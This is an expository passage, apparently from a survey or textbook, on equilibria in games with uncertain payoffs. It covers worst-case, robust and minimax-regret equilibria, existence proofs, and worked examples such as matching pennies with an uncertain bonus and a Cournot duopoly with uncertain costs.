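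With a continuum of actions, such as prices, this argument fails because a player who deviates slightly usually loses very little. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, show that arbitrarily small payoff errors can eliminate any equilibrium of such a game, since a small error can change sharply between nearby actions. They therefore limit errors in the slopes of the payoffs instead. The equilibria that survive every small slope error are at corners of the set of possible actions, where any move away lowers the player's payoff at a positive rate. For example, a player who picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as his payoff will pick 1, and will still pick 1 if the slope of his payoff is off by less than 1. If his payoff instead peaks at 1/2, any error in the slope there moves his best choice. As Lotidis and colleagues note,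 this standard is much stricter than requiring nearby games to have nearby, possibly different, equilibria.

### How often no common equilibrium exists

If every payoff is uncertain, a game without a pure equilibrium cannot have a common equilibrium, however small the errors. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, worked out how often games lack a pure equilibrium when their payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. He hoped that mixed strategies would rarely be necessary, because they are hard to compute and decision-makers dislike leaving a choice to chance.

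In a 2 by 2 game, player 1 has a better row against each column, and player 2 has a better column against each row. That makes 16 equally likely patterns of best replies. In two of them the best replies form a cycle, clockwise or anticlockwise, as in the inspection game, so 1/8 of these games have no pure equilibrium.

For larger tables, Dresher gives a formula that he credits to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman. A cell is a pure equilibrium if player 1's payoff is the highest in its column and player 2's is the highest in its row, which has probability 1/(rc). Two equilibria cannot share a row or a column, because the payoffs never tie. Counting the ways to place t equilibria and correcting for overlaps gives the probability of at least one:

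P = Σₜ (−1)ᵗ⁺¹ C(r, t) C(c, t) t! / (rc)ᵗ,

where C(r, t) is the number of ways to choose t rows out of r. As the table grows, the t-th term approaches (−1)ᵗ⁺¹/t!, and the sum approaches 1 − 1/e. The share of games without a pure equilibrium therefore tends to 1/e, or about 37%. Dresher proved that the limit is the same for any number of players. The preface to his memorandum concludes that mixed strategies are rarely optimal when players have many strategies, which seems a generous reading of 37%.

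In the other 63% of large games, an equilibrium still needs a large enough margin. If each payoff may be off by up to 0.05, each player's action must beat every alternative by at least 0.1. When payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this requirement multiplies the chance that a given cell qualifies by 0.9²ⁿ in a square table with n rows.

| Size of table | No pure equilibrium | A common equilibrium, with errors of up to 0.05 |
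|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 12.5% | 60% |
| 3 by 3 | 21.4% | 47% |
| 10 by 10 | 32.8% | 12% |
| Limit for large tables | 36.8% | 0% |

Large games often lack a robust pure equilibrium because the best of many random payoffs is usually only slightly better than the second best. If the error stays fixed as games grow, this small margin soon becomes a more common obstacle than the absence of any pure equilibrium.

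Ties widen this difference. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) considers games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Any cell where both players get 1 is a pure equilibrium, since neither can do better. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a 10 by 10 game almost certainly has such a cell. But the cell is guaranteed to remain an equilibrium under independent payoff errors only if each player would get 0 from every other action, given the other player's choice. Fewer than one in 10,000 of these games has a cell that meets this condition.

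Random zero-sum games are less likely to have a pure equilibrium than Dresher's general games, even when payoffs are known exactly. By a formula Dresher quotes, only two thirds of random 2 by 2 zero-sum games have one, and only about one in 9,200 of those with ten actions per player. The argument against mixing still applies when every possible payoff table is zero-sum, so almost no large random zero-sum game has a common equilibrium when every payoff is uncertain.

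Real games are not random draws. A game in which the players mainly want to coordinate is likely to have pure equilibria with comfortable margins.

### Treating each model as a separate criterion

We can also collect a player's payoffs in the different models into a vector, with one component for each model. Each player then has several criteria and no agreed way to trade them off. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, studied zero-sum games of this kind, where the payoff might consist of men, ships and money whose relative values nobody knows.

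Shapley defined two kinds of equilibrium. At a weak equilibrium point, no player has a deviation that is better in every component. If the components are models, the weak equilibrium points are the profiles we earlier called undominated across models. At a strong equilibrium point, no player has a deviation that is better in some component and worse in none. This is far less demanding than Hladík's strong equilibrium, because it allows a deviation to be much better in one component as long as it is worse in another.

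Shapley proved that the weak equilibrium points are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the games in which each player puts his own non-negative weights, not all zero, on the components. These weights correspond to the probabilities that support an undominated profile. For strong points, which also always exist, all the weights must be positive. When the two players' weights differ, the weighted game is usually not zero-sum.

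Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, concede that finding these sets may be extremely tedious, but argue that the sets reduce the range of weights anyone needs to compare. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, extends the result beyond finite games, to players who cannot rank every pair of outcomes. The equilibria of a game with such players are the union of the equilibria of certain games in which the players can rank every pair.

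The set of common equilibria is instead an intersection. Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games*, call a profile an ideal equilibrium if each player's strategy is at least as good as every alternative on every criterion. They prove that, under the usual ways of comparing vectors, the ideal equilibria are exactly the profiles that are equilibria for each criterion. If each player has two criteria, it is enough to check two games, one using everyone's first criterion and one using everyone's second. Games that mix first and second criteria add no further conditions, because each player's conditions depend only on that player's own criteria.

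Ideal equilibria can fail to exist even with a single player. In Deepan and colleagues' example, the player picks t between 0 and 1 and receives the vector (t, 1 − t). The first criterion is largest at t = 1 and the second at t = 0, so no t is an ideal equilibrium, although every t is both a weak and a strong equilibrium.

Deepan and colleagues also apply their result to interval payoffs, but in a different sense from Hladík's. They rank one interval above another if both its lower and its upper end are at least as high, so 5 to 7 is better than 4 to 6, although the first payoff could turn out to be 5 and the second 6. An ideal equilibrium then only has to be an equilibrium in two models, one with all payoffs at their lowest and one with all at their highest. By the result on mixtures, it is also an equilibrium whenever each player's payoffs all lie the same fraction of the way up their intervals.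 This suits payoffs that rise and fall together, like the employer's when the value of the output is uncertain, but it does not protect against independent errors.

Deepan and colleagues show that if the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary cases) and payoffs are continuous, any limit of games with ideal equilibria also has one. A game without an ideal equilibrium therefore still lacks one after any small enough change in its payoffs. But a game that has one can lose it after an arbitrarily small change. For example, two identical copies of the inspection game share an equilibrium, but they share none if the cost of working differs even slightly between them. Deepan and colleagues also prove that the set of ideal equilibria varies continuously at "most" games, in a topological sense. However, this result compares only games that have an ideal equilibrium, so it does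 not rule out losing the equilibrium after a small change.

### Mixing the same actions in every model

When no equilibrium is common to all models, the models may still have equilibria that use the same actions with different probabilities. In the inspection game, for instance, both players mix between their two actions whatever the costs. Hladík (2019), in *Support set invariancy for interval bimatrix games*, asks when every model has an equilibrium that uses exactly a given set of actions for each player. The paper also covers two weaker conditions, that the equilibrium uses only actions from those sets or that it uses all of them and possibly others.

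Hladík has a complete test for the exact version, but only partial tests for the other two. The complete test involves solving a finite number of linear systems, because each action in the sets needs to be checked only with its payoffs all at their lowest or all at their highest, and with the payoffs of the other actions at their highest. If both players have ten actions and use all of them, there are 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 systems. If we do not know which actions to test, there are 3¹⁰ + 3¹⁰, or about 118,000.

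His example is a symmetric game with four actions.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 5 | 25 to 28 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Second | 40 to 43 | 0 to 5 | 5 to 8 | 10 to 13 |
| Third | 10 to 13 | 15 to 18 | 20 to 25 | 0 to 3 |
| Fourth | 20 to 23 | 5 to 8 | 10 to 13 | 15 to 20 |

When every payoff is at its lowest, the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose the first three actions with probabilities 1/3, 8/15 and 2/15. But a model in which the first two actions have their lowest payoffs and the third has its highest has no equilibrium that uses exactly these three actions. If the opponent mixes the three so that the first two earn the same, the third earns more, so neither player would mix all three.

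Every model has an equilibrium within the first three actions, because both players choosing the third passes the pure test. Every model also has one within the first, second and fourth actions. Neither of Hladík's partial tests settles that case, but both players choosing the fourth action is a common equilibrium, because 15 is more than 8, 13 and 3.

Even the weaker property can fail in a 2 by 2 game. In an example from Lahiri (2026), *Lexicographic and Strictly Weighted Equilibrium Strategy Profiles*, each player gets between −1 and 1 if both choose the first action, between −1 and 0 if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. When all payoffs are at their lowest, the equilibria are the two ways of choosing differently and a fair coin toss by each player. When all payoffs are at their highest, the players choose the same action in every equilibrium. Lahiri lists only the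 equilibrium in which both choose the first, but both choosing the second is also one, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium in both cases.

Lahiri considers Hladík's strong equilibrium very restrictive and proposes replacing each interval with a weighted sum of its midpoint and width, with a negative weight on the width. This produces an ordinary game, which always has an equilibrium. But the method assumes that every payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, and players who know only the limits have no grounds for assuming that.

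## Matching pennies with an uncertain bonus, and why worst-case players reach an equilibrium

Games with uncertain payoffs often have no equilibrium common to all the possible models of the game. But in 2006 Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that if the game is finite and its payoffs are bounded, players who judge their strategies by the worst model always have an equilibrium. Matching pennies with an uncertain bonus shows how this caution produces an equilibrium. The same game has none if the players judge by the best model instead.

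In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the pennies match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Suppose a third party also pays player 1 a bonus. In model a, the bonus is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and in model b it is the reverse. Neither player knows which model is true. Player 2 gets no bonus, so his payoffs are the same in both models.

Let s be player 1's probability of heads minus his probability of tails, and let t be the same for player 2. Showing heads for certain is then 1, showing tails for certain is −1, and tossing a fair coin is 0. Player 1 wins st on average from the pennies, and his bonus averages s in model a and −s in model b. His expected payoff is therefore

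st + s in model a and st − s in model b,

while player 2's is −st in both.

In model a, player 1's payoff is s(t + 1), so he should always show heads unless player 2 always shows tails. But if player 1 always shows heads, player 2 should always show tails. Every equilibrium of model a therefore has t = −1, with s anywhere from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, every equilibrium of model b has t = 1, with s anywhere from −1 to 0, so the two models have no equilibrium in common.

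The two models have different equilibria however small the bonus is. If the bonus is k instead of 1, with k between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is s = 0 and t = −k in model a, and s = 0 and t = k in model b.

### A cautious player and an optimistic one

Suppose player 1 judges by the worst case. The bonus could be worth s or −s to him, so his guaranteed payoff is

st − |s|.

If t is strictly between −1 and 1, this is negative for every s except 0, so player 1 should toss a fair coin. Player 2 is then indifferent between heads and tails. The profile s = 0 with any t is therefore a worst-case equilibrium. There are no others. If s were positive, player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would then want s to be 0 or less. The same argument rules out a negative s.

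With a bonus of k, the worst-case equilibria have s = 0 and t anywhere from −k to k. They fill the gap between the two models' equilibria, and the gap closes as the bonus shrinks.

Now suppose player 1 is an optimist who judges each strategy by its best case. His payoff is st + |s|, which is highest at s = 1 if t is positive and at s = −1 if t is negative. At t = 0, heads and tails are each worth 1 to him, but a fair coin is worth 0 because its average bonus is zero in both models. So he never mixes. If he always shows heads, player 2 always shows tails, so player 1 switches to tails, player 2 switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. There is therefore no equilibrium, even though only player 1 is an optimist.

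| Player 2's t | Best replies of a worst-case player 1 | Best replies of a best-case player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | any s from −1 to 0 | −1 |
| between −1 and 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 and 1, but nothing between |
| between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | any s from 0 to 1 | 1 |

An equilibrium needs s = 0, since otherwise player 2 would choose a pure strategy and player 1 would want to change s in response. As t rises from −1 to 1, the cautious player's best replies cover every value of s, including 0, while the optimist's best replies jump from −1 to 1 and skip 0.

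### The existence theorem

Aghassi and Bertsimas's theorem covers every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that players may mix and U is bounded, meaning that the absolute value of every payoff in every model is at most some fixed number. U can have any shape, and here it contains just two models. If U is not closed, a strategy may have no worst model, and its guaranteed payoff is then the highest number that its expected payoff never falls below.

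The proof follows Nash's with one extra step. Fix the other players' strategies. In any one model m, player i's expected payoff uᵢ(x; m) is linear in his own strategy x, because it is a weighted average of his actions' payoffs. His guaranteed payoff ρᵢ(x) is the minimum of these linear functions over all the models. The minimum is usually not linear, but it is concave, which means that a mixture of two strategies guarantees at least the average of what they guarantee separately. To see this, mix strategies x and y with weights λ and 1 − λ to get z. In every model,

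uᵢ(z; m) = λuᵢ(x; m) + (1 − λ)uᵢ(y; m) ≥ λρᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)ρᵢ(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on m, so ρᵢ(z) is at least as large.

The set of best replies is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If x and y both guarantee the highest possible amount, any mixture of them guarantees at least as much, and nothing can guarantee more. This step fails for the optimist, because a maximum of linear functions is convex rather than concave. At t = 0, heads and tails are both best replies for him, but no mixture of them is.

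The guaranteed payoff also changes continuously with everyone's strategies. Because U is bounded, a small change in the probabilities has only a small effect on expected payoffs, and the same bound on that effect holds for every model, so the minimum over the models also changes little. Every player therefore has a best reply, and the limit of a sequence of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the opponents' strategies.

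These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If a rule assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the rule has the limit property just described, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Here the points are strategy profiles, and the rule assigns to each profile all combinations of worst-case best replies to it. A profile that belongs to the subset assigned to it is a worst-case equilibrium.

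The same proof works for players who minimise their largest possible regret, since that also amounts to maximising a minimum of linear functions. It extends to infinite action sets, such as the quantities a firm might produce, if the strategy sets are compact and convex, the payoffs are concave in a player's own strategy, and small changes in strategies have uniformly small effects across the models. Without such conditions, even a single model may have no equilibrium, as when two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins.

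The uncertain payoffs must also be bounded to guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose a burglar can break in or stay at home, and a guard can watch or sleep. The burglar gets 0 at home and 1 from breaking in while the guard sleeps, but pays a fine if the guard is watching. The guard gets 1 for watching during a break-in or sleeping when there is none, and 0 otherwise. If the fine is at most K, the worst-case equilibrium has the burglar breaking in half the time and the guard watching with probability 1/(1 + K). If the fine has no upper limit, any chance of meeting the guard exposes the burglar to an unlimited loss, so he stays at home for certain. The guard should then sleep for certain, but if he does, the burglar should break in for certain, and the guard should watch. The burglar never mixes, so there is no equilibrium, although the game has one for every known fine.

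### Existence in every game requires aversion to uncertainty

Worst-case players are extremely cautious, but milder caution also ensures an equilibrium. Azrieli and Teper (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, asked which attitudes to uncertainty ensure an equilibrium in every finite game. They list a player's expected payoffs in the different models as a vector f, and let J(f) be the value he puts on that vector. J(f) is the smallest payoff in f for a worst-case player, the largest for a best-case player, and the probability-weighted average for a player who assigns probabilities to the models. They assume only that J is continuous and that a player prefers higher payoffs.

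Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists in every game if and only if every player's J is quasi-concave. That is, for any vectors f and g and any weight α between 0 and 1,

J(αf + (1 − α)g) ≥ min{J(f), J(g)}.

Economists call this property uncertainty aversion, because averaging two vectors evens out the payoffs across models, which a player who dislikes uncertainty never objects to. In the bonus game, heads gives player 1 the bonus vector (1, −1), tails gives (−1, 1), and a fair coin gives (0, 0). A worst-case player values these at −1, −1 and 0, so he likes averaging, while a best-case player values them at 1, 1 and 0 and dislikes it.

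Quasi-concavity makes the best-reply sets convex, so one half of the theorem follows from Kakutani's argument. For the other half, Azrieli and Teper (2009), in the working-paper version of the same article, construct a game without an equilibrium for any player whose J is not quasi-concave. Such a player values two vectors f and g equally but values every mixture of them strictly less. They give him one action that yields f and another that yields g, and an opponent who wants to guess which action he chose. A correct guess moves the player's vector slightly towards the other one, which lowers its value to him, so he always wants to avoid the action that the opponent expects.

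Tossing a fair coin is never a best reply for this player, because it leaves him near the middle of f and g. If he uses any other mixture, one of his actions is more likely, and the opponent always guesses that action. The player then strictly prefers the other action, so the best replies cycle, as they do when an optimist plays matching pennies with the bonus.

Seeing players in equilibrium in one game does not show that they are averse to uncertainty, because optimists also have equilibria in many games. For example, a common equilibrium is an equilibrium under any attitude that respects higher payoffs, since a player who deviates from it does not gain in any model.

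Many players are presumably neither wholly cautious nor wholly optimistic. Lee and Walrand (2009), in *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, describe a player's attitude by a number π between 0 and 1. He gives weight π to the best case and 1 − π to the worst, a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed for individual decisions in 1951. In the bonus game, player 1's payoff becomes

st + (2π − 1)|s|.

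If π is at most 1/2, there is an equilibrium at s = t = 0. If π is above 1/2, player 1 never mixes and there is none.

With three models, even slight optimism can rule out an equilibrium. Suppose heads earns player 1 a bonus of 1 in model a only, tails earns him 1 in model b only, and neither earns a bonus in model c. His worst case is always model c, where the bonus is 0. His best case is model a or b, whichever rewards the action he is more likely to take. The best case adds π(1 + |s|)/2 to his payoff, so for any π above zero he prefers a pure strategy to a mixture, and the game has no equilibrium.

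Lee and Walrand prove that an equilibrium exists for every π in two-player games where players do not know each other's type, as long as each player has a single best reply that changes continuously. An optimist's best reply in the bonus game jumps from tails to heads, so their theorem does not apply to that game.

### The model each player prepares for

In a worst-case equilibrium, each player also acts as if he knew the true model. Suppose U is closed, bounded and convex, so it contains every mixture of its models. In the bonus game, for example, the bonus could be any number θ from −1 to 1 for heads and −θ for tails. Player 1's guaranteed payoff is still st − |s|, because his worst case is always at θ = −1 or θ = 1.

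Fix the others' strategies and let v be the most that player i can guarantee. His expected payoff is linear in his own strategy x and in the payoffs of the model m, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem

v = maxₓ minₘ uᵢ(x; m) = minₘ maxₓ uᵢ(x; m).

Let m\* be a model that gives the minimum on the right. No strategy earns more than v in m\*. But player i's equilibrium strategy earns at least v in every model, so it earns exactly v in m\*. It is therefore a best reply in m\*, and m\* is one of its worst models. Conversely, if x is a best reply in one of its own worst models, no other strategy can guarantee more, because none earns more in that model.

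In the bonus game, player 1 earns s(t + θ). Heads and tails earn him the same when θ = −t, so that is the model that supports his coin toss. If U contains only models a and b, this model is a mixture of the two, and an ordinary player who used the mixture's weights as the probabilities of a and b would accept the same strategy.

If the players' payoffs can vary independently, as in a table of intervals, we can combine each player's payoffs from that player's supporting model into one model. This model also belongs to U, so the worst-case equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a single possible model. In the inspection game, this is the model in which both costs are at their highest.

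If payoffs are linked, however, the two players may need different models. Suppose player 2 receives the same uncertain bonus θ for heads as player 1, plus a certain 1/2, and loses these amounts for tails. The only worst-case equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Player 1 is then indifferent between his actions only if θ = 0, and player 2 only if θ = −1/2. Each acts as if he knew the bonus, but they act on different values, at most one of which can be correct.

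The models that support the players' strategies can contradict each other in equilibrium, because a worst-case player does not need to believe the model that supports his strategy. In the original bonus game, player 1's supporting model is θ = −t, so it changes whenever player 2 changes his strategy. Player 2 knows nothing about the bonus, and his behaviour is no evidence about it, so θ = −t can hardly be what player 1 believes. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, similarly treats the probabilities in criteria of this kind as a description of how someone chooses.

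This is a good defence of the players' reasoning, but because of the contradiction, both players know in advance that at least one of them will wish he had chosen differently if both receive the bonus. In that case, player 1 would gain |θ| by switching to his best pure strategy and player 2 would gain |θ + 1/2|, and these gains add up to at least 1/2 whatever θ is.

### When nature moves before the coin lands

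As in the Left/Right game, mixing is a hedge. The coin protects player 1 against the uncertain bonus, so he strictly prefers it for every t between −1 and 1. Player 2's strategy therefore no longer has to take one exact value.

The protection depends on when nature chooses the model. In the worst-case definition, nature chooses without seeing how the coin lands. Suppose instead that a hostile third party sees player 1's penny and then sets the bonus. Player 1 gets −1 from the bonus whether he shows heads or tails, so his payoff is st − 1. This is ordinary matching pennies with a fixed loss, and its only equilibrium is s = t = 0. In this equilibrium, tossing the coin gives player 1 an expected payoff of −1, the same as choosing heads or tails, so he has no reason of his own to toss it.

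Even if nature moves first, player 1 benefits from tossing a coin only if he sticks to the result. Suppose t is below 1 and the coin lands heads. Showing heads guarantees him t − 1, which is negative, while tossing again guarantees 0. He would therefore rather toss again, and the same would be true after the next toss. He needs some way to bind himself, such as a machine that tosses the coin and shows the result without asking him.

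The right order depends on the situation. If the bonus is a fact that player 1 has not yet learned, it cannot depend on his coin, but it might if somebody who wants to hurt him chooses it.

### Computing worst-case equilibria

Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists without showing how to find it. With finitely many models, however, we can write the equilibrium conditions as a system of inequalities. Let xₐ be the probability that player i gives to action a. His strategy is a worst-case best reply if and only if there are a number v and probabilities p(m) such that

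- v ≤ Σₐ xₐ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ; m) for every model m
- v ≥ Σₘ p(m) uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ; m) for every action a.

His strategy guarantees at least v by the first condition. No strategy earns more than v on average over the models, by the second condition, so none can guarantee more than v. The minimax theorem ensures that suitable probabilities exist whenever the strategy is a best reply.

In the bonus game, the conditions for player 1 are v ≤ st − |s| and v ≥ |t + 2p − 1|, where p is the probability of model a. The first makes v at most 0 and the second makes it at least 0, so v = 0, p = (1 − t)/2 and st = |s|. Player 2 has no uncertainty, so his expected payoff −st must be at least |s|, which he could earn with a pure strategy. Since st = |s|, this means −|s| ≥ |s|, so s = 0.

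Larger games are harder to solve because the system is multilinear, meaning it contains products of different unknowns but no squares or higher powers. In an ordinary two-player game, the conditions become linear once we guess which actions each player uses, but here products of model probabilities and the opponent's probabilities remain even after that guess. Aghassi and Bertsimas derived a multilinear system for the case where U is a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides, and Loizou extended the approach to players who know a set of probability distributions.

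Loizou searches for solutions with numerical methods such as steepest descent and Newton's method, which start from a guess and improve it step by step. These methods find only a sample of the equilibria, and only approximately. They can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, so anyone who uses them should check the result against the inequalities.

*Nash equilibria with partial monitoring; Computation and Lemke-Howson algorithm* (Perchet, 2013) studies two-player games in which players see only messages about each other's actions and judge their strategies by the worst behaviour consistent with those messages. Under certain conditions, each player has a finite list of mixed strategies that contains a best reply to everything the opponent might do. We can then simplify the problem by treating each strategy on the list as a single action and solving an ordinary game.

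In the bonus game, player 1's list is heads, tails and a fair coin. The table shows his guaranteed payoff first, then player 2's expected payoff.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 0, −1 | −2, 1 |
| Player 1 tosses a coin | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −2, 1 | 0, −1 |

The Nash equilibria of this table are all the strategy pairs in which player 1 chooses the coin and player 2 chooses any strategy. These are exactly the worst-case equilibria of the original game.

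The reduction works when uncertainty is linear in the opponent's strategy, meaning that the set of payoffs a player might face against a mixture is the weighted average of the sets he might face against each action in it. The bonus game meets this condition because the bonus does not depend on what player 2 does. Perchet (2020) shows that under a linearity assumption of this kind the reduction takes polynomial time, though solving the resulting ordinary game can still be hard.

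When the condition fails, the auxiliary game can have equilibria that the original game lacks. For partial monitoring, Perchet instead adapts the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games. It labels each pair of strategies with the actions that are either unused or best replies. A pair with every label is an equilibrium, because every action used is a best reply. The algorithm drops one label and moves from corner to corner of the strategy sets until it reaches a pair with every label again. This works in non-degenerate games, which have an odd number of equilibria. The bonus game has a continuum of equilibria, so it is degenerate.

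Perchet warns that even the adapted method can fail when payoffs are uncertain, because a player may need an infinite set of best replies. He adds that games with two actions per player avoid this problem, but the Left/Right game is a counterexample. If the opponent chooses Left with probability q between 1/3 and 2/3, a worst-case player's only best reply is to choose Left with probability 1 − q. This reply is different for each q, so the player needs infinitely many.

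### When the opponent's behaviour is uncertain

Players may also know the payoffs but be unsure what their opponents will do. In matching pennies the two kinds of uncertainty can be equivalent. Suppose there is no bonus, but player 1 fears that player 2's t could be off by up to k in either direction. As long as t stays at least k away from −1 and 1, player 1's guaranteed payoff is st − k|s|, the same as with an uncertain bonus of size k.

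In 1996, Peter Klibanoff proposed an equilibrium in which each player considers a set of possible strategies for his opponents and maximises his lowest expected payoff over that set. The set must include the opponents' true strategies but is otherwise unrestricted, so the definition allows a wide range of outcomes. If each player's set contains only the true strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If it contains every strategy the opponents could use, each player uses his security strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff.

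In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues add such a limit. Each player considers every strategy within a fixed distance of what his opponents do in equilibrium. The distance depends on how much probability one would have to shift between actions and how far apart those actions are. A limit of zero gives Nash equilibrium, and a large enough limit gives security strategies. Lanzetti and colleagues reject the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how probability distributions differ, because sets based on it would not protect a player against actions that his opponents never take in equilibrium.

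Their example is an autonomous car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if they cross, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for them. In another, the family crosses and the car stops, which is dangerous if its sensors fail. The security strategies are for the car to stop and the family to wait, so nobody moves. At a suitable distance, the robust equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. A sensible driver would also slow down, although this outcome is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair of security strategies.

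The set of strategies a player considers now depends on the equilibrium itself, so the existence proof also requires that set to change continuously as the opponents' strategies change. Lanzetti and colleagues show that their sets always meet this condition, so an equilibrium exists whenever the usual conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium hold. They also prove that computing one in a finite game is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than computing a Nash equilibrium.

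A player may also remain unsure about his opponents because he sees too little of what they do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to beliefs that his own observations do not contradict, even if those beliefs are wrong. Perchet showed in his 2014 note that robust equilibria, in his general sense, are a selection of self-confirming equilibria.

Formenti studies large populations who play a game again and again with limited feedback, and who suspect that all their models of their opponents are wrong. Such a player might evaluate an action by

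min over p of {expected payoff under p + c(p)},

where p is a possible description of the opponents' behaviour and c(p) is a penalty that grows as p departs from a reference description. The worst-case rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. With a gradual penalty, players give some weight to unlikely behaviour without treating it as seriously as the behaviour they expect.

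Formenti calls a profile a robust Nash equilibrium if every action in use remains optimal under such a rule when the reference is the opponents' true behaviour. This is another meaning of the phrase, and under it randomizing cannot serve as a hedge, since each action must be optimal by itself. These equilibria exist if the measures of distance between descriptions are continuous, but they can differ from ordinary Nash equilibria. In the inspection game with known costs, an employee who works gets the same wage whatever the employer does, while the payoff from shirking depends on the inspection rate. At the Nash inspection rate the two actions earn the same on average, so an employee with even slight doubts about that rate may strictly prefer to work.

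## A duopoly with uncertain costs, and approximate equilibria

Even when no profile is an equilibrium in every possible model, one may be nearly an equilibrium in all of them. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. In a duopoly where the firms do not know their costs, cautious firms do not choose the profile that comes closest to equilibrium in every model.

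The firms sell identical goods, and each chooses an output between 0 and 50. The price is 100 minus their total output. Both have the same unit cost c, which they know only to lie between 10 and 22. If they produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns

(100 − c − q₁ − q₂)q₁,

and firm 2's profit has the same form. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly.

Firm 1's best reply to q₂ is (100 − c − q₂)/2. In equilibrium each firm therefore produces (100 − c)/3, which is 30 if c = 10 and 26 if c = 22. Every cost gives a different output, so the models have no common equilibrium.

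A higher cost lowers a firm's profit at any positive output, so worst-case firms act as if c = 22. In the only worst-case equilibrium, each produces 26, which guarantees it a profit of 676.

### Why caution raises profits here

If c is really 10, the cautious firms each earn 38 × 26 = 988. If both had known the cost, each would have produced 30 and earned only 900. But each firm still has a regret of 36, because it could have earned 1,024 by producing 32, its best reply to the other firm's 26.

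The firms earn more because caution moves them towards the output that is best for them jointly, which is 22.5 each at c = 10. In the ordinary equilibrium they produce more than this because each firm ignores how its extra output lowers the price its rival receives. If one firm cut its output from 30 to 26 while its rival stayed at 30, its profit would fall by 16. If the rival then made the same cut, the first firm's profit would rise by 104.

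Each firm thus benefits from its rival's caution but loses profit from its own. Learning that c = 10 raises a firm's profit by 36 if its rival goes on producing 26, but if both firms learn it, each earns 88 less. The firms' caution raises the price from 40 to 48, which reduces consumer surplus (half the square of total output) by 448 and increases the firms' combined profit by 176.

Too much caution can also reduce profits. If the cost could be higher than 55, firms that plan for the worst case would each produce less than 15, and at c = 10 they would earn less than 900.

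### The smallest regret

Suppose both firms produce q, and let r = (100 − c − q)/2 be the best reply to q. Producing r earns r², and producing q earns (2r − q)q. The regret is the difference, r² − 2rq + q² = (r − q)², or

((100 − c − 3q)/2)².

At q = 28, the expression inside the square runs from 3 at c = 10 to −3 at c = 22. Neither firm can gain more than 9 by switching, so both firms producing 28 is a 9-equilibrium in every model.

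No profile does better. If the outputs differ, firm 1's regret is ((100 − c − 2q₁ − q₂)/2)². Since 100 − c ranges from 78 to 90, at least one of these endpoints is 6 or more away from 2q₁ + q₂, so the worst-case regret is at least 9. Randomising increases a firm's regret by the variance of its output.

| Output of each firm | Profit if c = 10 | Regret if c = 10 | Profit if c = 22 | Regret if c = 22 |
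|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 988 | 36 | 676 | 0 |
| 28 | 952 | 9 | 616 | 9 |
| 30 | 900 | 0 | 540 | 36 |

The equilibrium outputs therefore depend on what the firms aim for. Firms that maximize their worst-case payoff produce 26 each. If both produced 28, either one would cut its output to 25, raising its worst-case payoff from 616 to 625. Firms that minimize their worst-case regret produce 28 each. If both produced 26, either one would increase its output to 29, lowering its worst-case regret from 36 to 9. No pair of outputs is an exact equilibrium at every cost.

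Both firms could guarantee themselves more than 676 by producing 19.5 each, but neither would stick to that output.

### Minimax-regret equilibrium

Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, based an equilibrium concept on regret. In their games, each player knows his own payoffs but only a set of possibilities for the others'. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, each player's strategy minimises his largest regret over those possibilities, given the others' strategies. Hyafil and Boutilier proposed this concept partly because common equilibria may not exist.

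Hyafil and Boutilier prove that a minimax-regret equilibrium exists in mixed strategies if there are finitely many players, actions and possible payoff functions. Their proof uses the same kind of argument as for worst-case players. There may be no equilibrium in pure strategies, and they leave open what happens when private payoffs vary continuously. Their theorem doesn't cover the duopoly, because its outputs and costs are continuous, but the duopoly still has a minimax-regret equilibrium, in which each firm produces 28.

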